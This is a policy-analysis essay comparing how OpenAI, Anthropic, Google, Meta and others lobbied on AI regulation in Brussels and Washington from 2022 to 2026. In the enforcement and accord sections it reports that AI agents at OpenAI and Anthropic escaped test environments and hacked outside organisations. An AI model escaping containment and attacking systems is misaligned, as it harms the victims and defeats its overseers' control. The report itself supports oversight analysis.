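This is a real change from 2024, when OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It is consistent with OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since matching laws would largely solve that problem. OpenAI's support for compulsory audits also goes further than SB 53 did. But by then OpenAI had failed to get state laws blocked, and if it expected regulation anyway, it had good reason to help write it.

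Anthropic backed a competing bill in Illinois. Both companies therefore supported state regulation there, and only the details of the bills could show which company wanted stricter rules. They still differed on what Congress should do. Amodei's November 2026 proposal would let states go further than federal law in most areas, which would preserve much of the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI had complained about since 2024.

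## The same companies in Brussels and Washington

The European Union passed a law regulating frontier models while Congress was still debating whether to regulate them. By 2025 the same companies were dealing with a government in Brussels that wanted binding rules and one in Washington that didn't. Comparing what they did in the two places helps show how much a company's position depends on its audience. The comparison is limited because a company can argue about a proposed law but has to obey an existing one.

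### OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act

Five weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had privately tried to narrow the EU's AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on records TIME obtained from the European Commission, the EU's executive, through freedom of information requests.

The draft Act kept its strictest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, for "high risk" systems. OpenAI feared that this category would include all general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. Three of its employees raised the problem with Commission officials in June 2022, and in September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it accepted that people could put the model to high-risk uses. Among other changes, OpenAI wanted lawmakers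 to:

- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work;
- exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions;
- let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a potentially lengthy official assessment first.

The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It also put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category, with fewer duties than high-risk systems. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so the outcome doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes. The Parliament still had to negotiate this version with national governments, although Perrigo calls it the final text.

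OpenAI answered that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the 2022 draft, and that the Act had changed substantially since. It said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed to make those measures a legal minimum.

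The dates weaken the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI wrote the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony. At the one 2023 meeting that TIME describes, on 31 March, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and explained its approach of learning from public releases. The documents therefore don't show the company asking for strict rules in public and weaker ones in private in the same month. Altman criticised the Act openly that May, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He later said it had no plans to leave.

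The two requests are also compatible, since Altman wanted licences only for future models far more capable than GPT-3. But the white paper shows that in 2022 OpenAI was already resisting strict rules on the products it sold, so it is too simple to say that the company favoured regulation until 2025.

Google's position seems to have changed even less. Google and Microsoft had told EU officials that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems. Google made much the same argument in Washington in 2025, when it said that developers should not be responsible for customers' misuse.

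### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. About three weeks earlier, the Commission had published a Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the chapter on safety and security is for the few that make the most advanced ones.

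The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

OpenAI considered the code a workable way to meet European rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Smith was more guarded, saying only that Microsoft would "likely" sign, according to Reuters' *Meta claims EU code could stifle AI Innovation* (2025). The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google agreed on 30 July but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. xAI followed a day later, saying that part of the Act and the code promoted safety but calling other parts "profoundly detrimental to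 innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act (Kroet, 2025).

The same law applied to each company regardless of what it signed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that doesn't follow the code must demonstrate compliance another way. Meta still has to obey the whole Act, and xAI still has duties on transparency and copyright. Signing mostly makes compliance easier. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signers could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

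A company that disliked the Act therefore had good reason to sign, as Google and xAI did while complaining about it. Refusing put Meta at a disadvantage in Brussels, so its refusal is somewhat better evidence of its views than the other companies' signatures are of theirs. But refusing may have helped Meta in Washington, where the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

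The signatures also fit what OpenAI and Google said about American states. Both complained about a patchwork of state laws, and the AI Act is a single law for 27 countries, so a company could accept it and still oppose fifty different sets of rules at home. Meta refused to sign a code that applied across the whole bloc, which suggests that fragmentation was not its only objection.

### What the safety chapter requires

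*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety duties. A company that signs has to write a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers, describes the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of confirming the framework. Every update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. This would make it much harder to drop a promise quietly, as Anthropic did when it left the change out of its main list of revisions.

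The company must also carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Independent experts must also evaluate the model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, and the company must specify which kinds of attackers its security should stop. It must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the severity, then update the authorities every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

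Under the code, the company itself decides whether a risk is acceptable. Neither the code nor the Act requires official approval before release, so OpenAI could call prior approval "disastrous" in May 2025 and sign the code that summer without contradicting itself. But the code is stronger than the voluntary arrangements OpenAI and Google had requested in March.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's SB 53. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warn that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to update it.

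CSET describes the benefit of signing the code as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies with the Act if it follows the code. But under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

### OpenAI's commitments and requests compared

OpenAI makes a good test case because it signed the whole code and also published its full submission to the White House.

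| Subject | The code OpenAI signed in 2025 | What OpenAI asked of Washington in March 2025 | Are they inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write one, follow it and give it to the AI Office | No duty to have one | Partly |
| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Companies share information if they choose | Partly |
| Outside evaluation | Independent experts normally test the most advanced models | Voluntary testing with the government | Most clearly |
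| Copyright | Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Treat training as fair use | No |

The copyright row is the easiest to explain, because a company can promise to obey European copyright law without conceding anything about what American law allows. There is more tension over disclosure, because companies have to publish summaries of their training content in Europe, while AI Progress, a coalition that includes OpenAI, asked American officials not to let governments force companies to disclose their datasets. But obeying a disclosure rule in one place doesn't commit a company to recommending it in another.

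The framework and incident rows are less clear. OpenAI already had a safety framework when it signed the code, so the new requirement was to show that framework to a regulator. The scheme OpenAI proposed to the White House had no duty to report incidents, which makes it weaker than the code, but OpenAI never told the White House that incident reporting was a bad idea.

The usual defence is harder to make for outside evaluation. OpenAI presented its voluntary scheme as a way to protect the freedom to innovate. But once it pays independent experts to test a model for Europe, an American rule that accepted the same tests would cost it very little more. It might still fear lawsuits, fines or slightly different requirements.

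OpenAI's signature on the code doesn't show whether it supports binding safety rules. A company that wants such rules everywhere would sign, but so would one that opposes them and wants to sell in Europe with as little legal trouble as possible. In Washington, the first company would ask for similar duties and the second for a voluntary scheme, which is what OpenAI asked for.

In OpenAI's defense, the final code didn't exist in March 2025. But that August, OpenAI asked California to accept a signature on the code in place of the state's own requirements. It was using the code to avoid a second set of duties, and did not ask any American government to enact the code's requirements. In 2026 it moved closer to the code on audits by backing an Illinois bill that would require them.

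Anthropic's signature is easier to reconcile with its requests, because the code contains versions of the mandatory testing and disclosure that Anthropic asked for in 2023. But the code is stricter than Anthropic's March 2025 submission, since it requires evaluation even if no government has found evidence of a critical risk.

### Enforcement from August 2026

For the code's first year, the AI Office could ask companies about their compliance but could not fine them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that companies generally have until August 2027 to make their older models comply.

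The Commission gained these powers just after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July. The first reported use of the powers came in September, when the Commission asked several developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

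In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the hacks, including whether anyone in the EU was affected. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Neither company has been found to have broken the Act.

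The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the hacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers disputed that reading in October. Signatories of the code recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release.

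If OpenAI or Anthropic relies on the research exemption, it will be arguing for a narrow reading of the law after signing a code based on a broad one. That would be a legitimate defence, and almost any company facing a fine would consider it. But the companies' replies could reveal more about their attitude to binding rules than their signatures did, because they now have something to lose by accepting the broad reading.

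### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon do not appear on the published lists of signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government did not sign, although its treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

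The lists differ in other respects. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, and says the statement is still open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, names nine governments, now including Britain and Japan. It names nine companies and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not. Anyone who codes the declaration should record which copy they used.

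For the three frontier companies that signed it, the Paris Call is mostly weaker than the code they had already signed. In the declaration, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", while the code makes it the default. The declaration has no fines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement. Developers do make one fairly specific promise, to have ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use.

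Google's absence shows why a missing signature is hard to interpret. Google had accepted stricter duties under the code in 2025, so the Paris Call's testing demands can hardly explain why it did not sign. Companies also signed promises in Washington that autumn. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) covers a "morally binding" accord from late September. In December the White House said that companies including Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors under the accord. So all three had accepted some outside scrutiny at home without joining the Paris declaration.

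## Competing explanations for the shift

Most frontier AI companies asked the US federal government for less regulation in 2025 than in 2023, but there is little agreement about why. At least six explanations fit part of the record, and more than one can apply to the same company.

Platformer's columnist thought the companies had adapted to a new administration after Vance's Paris speech. A more cynical explanation is that they wanted goodwill from a government that awards contracts and grants permits and approvals. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* describes technology leaders "scrambling to cozy up" to the Trump administration while Amodei stayed away from White House events. Altman's explanation to the Senate was mostly competition with China. That argument became more urgent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released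 R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now complained that OpenAI asked for regulation and then resisted actual rules. On that view, OpenAI's commercial interest never changed, and became visible only when legislators drafted rules. Altman told Schatz that he had become "more afraid" of excessive regulation, which suggests that his beliefs changed instead. A third possible explanation is that companies gave different answers only because the government asked about accountability in 2023 and about American dominance in 2025.

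These explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | When positions should change | Should they differ by audience? | Which companies should change most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New administration | After November 2024, and whenever the administration changes its mind | Yes, softer in Washington than elsewhere | All of them, about equally |
| Goodwill | When a company wants something from the government | Yes, and blunter in private | Those that need the most from it |
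| Competition | When rivals catch up | Not much | Those losing their lead |
| Constant commercial interest | When a rule becomes concrete, under any president | Warm in speeches, critical in detailed letters | Those the rule would cost most |
| Changed beliefs | After new evidence about AI or regulation | No | Those whose leaders changed their minds |
| Changed questions | When the question changes | Yes, following the question | All that answer the same question |

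### Opposition that began before the election

OpenAI lobbied Brussels for narrower rules in 2022, Altman openly criticised the AI Act in 2023, and the company opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, eleven weeks before Trump won the election. Trump's presidency did not cause these actions, since they all came before he took office in 2025. A constant commercial interest explains them much better, because the company was facing a specific legislative proposal each time.

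The early dates weaken the new-administration explanation less than they seem to, because it doesn't have to account for all resistance to regulation. OpenAI could have disliked a state bill and a European draft in 2024 while still wanting federal licences for future models. The explanation only has to account for why OpenAI stopped asking for them. It supported licensing in June 2023 and proposed a voluntary partnership in March 2025, but no public document shows when in those 21 months it changed its position. The three federal bills it backed in August 2024 put no restrictions on developers, which is weak evidence that it had already lost interest in licensing. But by then Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's executive order, so OpenAI might have been preparing for either election result.

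DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, so timing alone cannot separate the effects of the two events. Altman had also raised competition with China in 2023, so DeepSeek strengthened an argument he already had. In their March 2025 submissions, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as a sign that America's lead was shrinking, while Anthropic cited R1's answers to questions about biological weapons to argue for government testing.

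Competition explains changes in the companies' own safety frameworks better than changes in their requests to government. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026 both refer to what rivals do. But a company that fears being undercut should want a law that binds its rivals too, so competition among American companies should lead to weaker promises and stronger calls for regulation. Competition gives a company reason to oppose regulation only when a rival is beyond the reach of American law.

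### One administration, several answers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dealt with the same new administration and answered the same request for comments. OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption, while Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53. Neither the change of administration nor the request for comments can explain that difference.

The need for government goodwill could explain why Anthropic opposed the ban on state AI laws if it needed less from the government than other AI companies did, but this is doubtful. Anthropic wanted federal help with power supplies and sold its models to federal agencies. In July 2025, the same month the Senate rejected the ban, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Disagreeing with the administration about state laws apparently still had few consequences for Anthropic that summer.

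Pressure from the administration changed Anthropic's wording more than its position. In October 2025, after the White House attacked the company, Amodei published a statement that agreed warmly with Vance, praised Trump's AI Action Plan and mentioned that Anthropic was offering its models to the whole federal government for $1. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* interpreted the statement as a response to administration pressure, and that interpretation is hard to dispute. But Amodei also defended SB 53 in the statement and did not apologise for opposing the ban.

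Changed beliefs could account for differences between companies, since each has its own leaders. But there is little sign that any of these leaders came to think AI was safer. Amodei's estimate of the risk did not fall, and Altman expected AGI sooner in 2025 than he had in 2023. Pérez-Urbina connects a general rise in techno-optimism among executives with ChatGPT's launch, two years before the election, but the 14 texts analyzed are too few to establish this. Altman did say that his opinion of regulation had changed. That may be true, but a company that had always disliked binding rules would readily say the same.

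### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

By early 2026, the consequences of disagreeing with the administration had become much more serious. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use of Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

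On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the armed forces to sabotage or spying. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day, and within hours OpenAI had its own Pentagon deal.

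The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had also threatened action that would have treated the company as essential to national security, which the court found hard to reconcile with the claim that it was a security risk. Hegseth's department had also continued to negotiate after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

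Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged a designation under a different law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the federal appeals court there rejected its petitions on 25 September and that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

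A company that put goodwill first would have dropped the two restrictions. Anthropic kept them, even though Hegseth had told it what the consequences would be. Its refusal is a costly signal, a kind of evidence missing from most of the record. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It could probably survive that loss, because by August its sales were running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026).

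The dispute is weaker evidence about regulation, because it concerned how a customer could use a product. But Amodei linked the dispute to regulation in a memo to staff obtained by The Information. According to The Decoder, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump or offered "dictator-style praise", and because it had "supported AI regulation which is against their agenda". On the donations he had in mind, Futurism's *Agnus Amodei* reports that Brockman gave $25 million to a Trump super PAC and that Altman gave $1 million to the inauguration fund in late 2024.

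The memo is the best-known statement of the goodwill explanation, but Amodei was angry when he wrote it and was writing about a competitor. Six days later, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Altman seems to have responded to the memo too. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. On this more flattering account of adapting to a new administration, a company owes an elected government some cooperation even if it disagrees with the government's policies.

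The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic can't explain what companies wrote in March 2025, because it came later. It could have frightened them afterwards, but it did not silence everyone. In March 2026, four trade groups, including TechNet and CCIA, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and some OpenAI and Google employees filed one in their personal capacities. A trade group's brief lets a company object without filing under its own name.

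### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as signatories, but not Microsoft. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

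The accord is voluntary, like the White House commitments of July 2023. It goes further on auditing, because the 2023 text did not say who would audit the companies, but it is weaker on plans for binding rules. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time that Biden's staff were already preparing an executive order when they announced the 2023 commitments, whereas Basu finds only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations" in the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

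An administration that had spent 18 months removing burdens was now asking for auditors, which ought to be a good test. Unfortunately, almost every explanation predicts that the companies would sign:

- Companies that adapt to the administration would follow it towards safety as readily as away from it.
- Companies that want goodwill would not turn down the president in front of cameras.
- Companies worried about competition lose little if their main American rivals sign too.
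- Companies that dislike binding rules would prefer a one-page promise to a law.
- Leaders alarmed by that summer's escaped agents would welcome more checks.
- Companies that answer whatever the government asks would offer controls when it asks for controls.

The companies' requests beyond the accord are more revealing. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and in November he outlined a federal law with compulsory testing and speed limits. OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability the same month, but with no enforcer. The explanations that companies were adapting to the administration or courting it don't predict requests that go further than the administration wants. Meta and xAI fit those explanations better. Zuckerberg signed the accord but rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown, and Musk backed Amodei's September plan but made no detailed request of his own.

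The natural explanation for what Anthropic and OpenAI did is that their beliefs changed, because their own agents had just broken into other organisations' systems. Outside pressure is another possible explanation. The same incidents brought questions from the European Commission and a great deal of bad publicity, and companies in trouble often come out in favour of sensible rules. Axios had suggested in April that AI companies can float sweeping ideas that are unlikely to pass and "still claim they warned Washington". Amodei's outline is less open to that criticism than most proposals because it is detailed enough for Congress to use. Anthropic's response if a bill based on the outline gets close to a vote will be a better test of its motives.

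Anthropic's message varied by audience in 2026 too. In September alone, Amodei called publicly for slower AI development and signed an accord that Trump praised for its "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These positions don't contradict each other, since a prospectus has to list risks and guests at the White House tend to be polite. But someone who read only one of the three documents would get a very different idea of what Anthropic wanted depending on which one it was.

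### Two charges of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when the companies a government is supposed to regulate shape its rules to benefit themselves. Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of it.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025, in reply to an essay in which Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

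Clark called the accusation of regulatory capture "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei replied in more detail that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

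Amodei's argument about start-ups is stronger than Sacks's, because a law that exempts small companies is unlikely to crush them. Sacks's claim about responsibility is also almost certainly wrong. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Anthropic never fully supported SB 1047.

The exemption is not evidence against a narrower version of the charge, which is that Anthropic wants rules that cost its large rivals more than they cost Anthropic. SB 53 fit that description, since Anthropic already did most of what it required, but a disclosure law with small fines does little harm to Google.

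Sacks made a better argument in August 2026, after Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies down and help smaller competitors. Amodei noted that many of the rules Anthropic had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or cheap training runs. Sacks then wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences, and would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Exemptions would not shorten the wait for companies that still needed approval.

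Exemptions may not protect every small company. Many start-ups build on models whose weights a larger developer has published. If a rule stopped that developer from publishing weights, these start-ups would lose the model even though the rule exempted them. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but only the text of a bill could show whether they would. The proposals he made in November are also much more demanding than SB 53, so a defence based on that law doesn't automatically apply to them.

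Kahn sides with Amodei and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they face plenty of regulation. The comparison somewhat understates the barriers to entering the AI industry, where companies need billions of dollars of chips. Amodei accepts that the cost of computing power tends to concentrate the industry, with or without regulation.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen argues the opposite, that deregulation is the real favour to industry. He called the White House's March 2026 framework a "hollow document" whose only tough provision, preemption of state laws, delivers "Big Tech's top policy priority". Other critics told Bloomberg Government that the framework rewarded companies that had donated to Trump's inauguration, his White House ballroom or political campaigns.

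OpenAI and Google asked for preemption in March 2025, and the administration later pressed Congress for it. But a match between a policy and a group's wishes does not by itself prove capture, a point Tran and colleagues take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. The administration might have wanted the same thing anyway. In 2024, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Vance gave his Paris speech a month before the companies' submissions were due. If the companies were following the administration's position, their requests did not cause it. To show capture, Weissman would need evidence that officials changed a policy because of the companies' money or arguments, and that the change harmed the public.

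The administration has also done things that a captured government would probably avoid. It imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline, banned the company from federal work and asked the biggest developers to hire auditors. The first two actions might suit Anthropic's competitors, though, so they don't rule out capture by them. Congress has been less obliging than the White House. For example, the Senate rejected the ban on state laws.

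Neither charge has been proved, but the second has more support in one respect, because large companies asked for a specific policy that would free them from rules and the president adopted it. Sacks, by contrast, has to argue that a company is seeking an advantage from rules that would bind it too. A third possibility combines the two. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. An accord that relies on self-policing would fit this pattern, though the White House presented it.

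### Research on companies and changing presidents

Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, offer some evidence on how companies behave when the president changes. They used a language model to analyze roughly 52,000 news articles and press releases and found 9,917 public stances by 836 large companies between 2008 and mid-2025. The stances covered nine partisan issues, such as climate change, abortion and guns, but not AI.

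Donations rose before elections, and lobbying tended to rise when policymaking was busiest. Public stances followed neither pattern. They increased when an issue was in the news but were no more common just after an election, when a company might hope to influence new officials. The average company took about two stances in 2021 and 0.7 in 2024. Companies were therefore taking fewer stances well before Trump returned to office, which is a reason not to attribute every corporate retreat to his second term.

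These findings fit 2023 fairly well. AI executives called for regulation when ChatGPT was getting heavy news coverage and no election was near. The findings are a less reliable guide to 2025. Conway and colleagues studied issues that were mostly remote from the companies' core business, and only 3% of the stances cited the company's own interests in support of a policy. AI regulation directly affects an AI company's core business, so the company's positions may respond to the political calendar, as its lobbying does. The study also left out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because none of them was in the S&P 500.

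One study found that when a company's leadership included more Democrats than before, the company took more liberal stances. Leaders' politics may therefore help explain why companies facing the same president differ, including how Anthropic and xAI responded to Trump, but nobody has tested this for AI policy.

Research on federal rulemaking is also mixed on capture. Tran and colleagues review early studies that found little sign of disproportionate business influence and later studies, with more data, that did find it. They also describe Love's study of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, under both Trump and Biden. When agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often quote well-resourced groups but reject their requests.

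### What the public record can't separate

Adapting to an administration and seeking its goodwill differ only in motive. Both explanations predict softer policy requests after November 2024, and a company's own leaders might not know which motive they had. Competition with China is almost as hard to separate from these explanations, because the timing coincides and the new officials also wanted to hear about "beating China." Outsiders can't distinguish a constant dislike of binding rules from a sincere new fear of overregulation without evidence of what a company's leaders thought in 2023.

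Private documents could separate them. For OpenAI, whose position on licensing changed most, the useful ones would be:

| Document | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Policy memos on licensing, June 2023 to March 2025 | If OpenAI dropped licensing before November 2024, the new administration wasn't the cause |
| Drafts of the March 2025 submission, with comments | Whether someone removed a stronger request, and whether they gave Trump, DeepSeek or the 15-page limit as the reason |
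| Draft legislation from 2023 | A company that wanted licences would probably have written a bill or helped a senator write one |
| Messages to officials about permits and contracts | Whether anyone offered political support in return for help |
| Risk assessments for the board | Whether leaders privately came to think AI was less dangerous |

Some documents like these become public. TIME obtained OpenAI's 2022 white paper through a freedom of information request in Brussels, and Anthropic's lawsuit put three months of emails between Amodei and a senior Pentagon official into the court record. Americans can request correspondence from OSTP and the Commerce Department under a similar law. That law doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, whose records the public can't request until five years after he leaves office.
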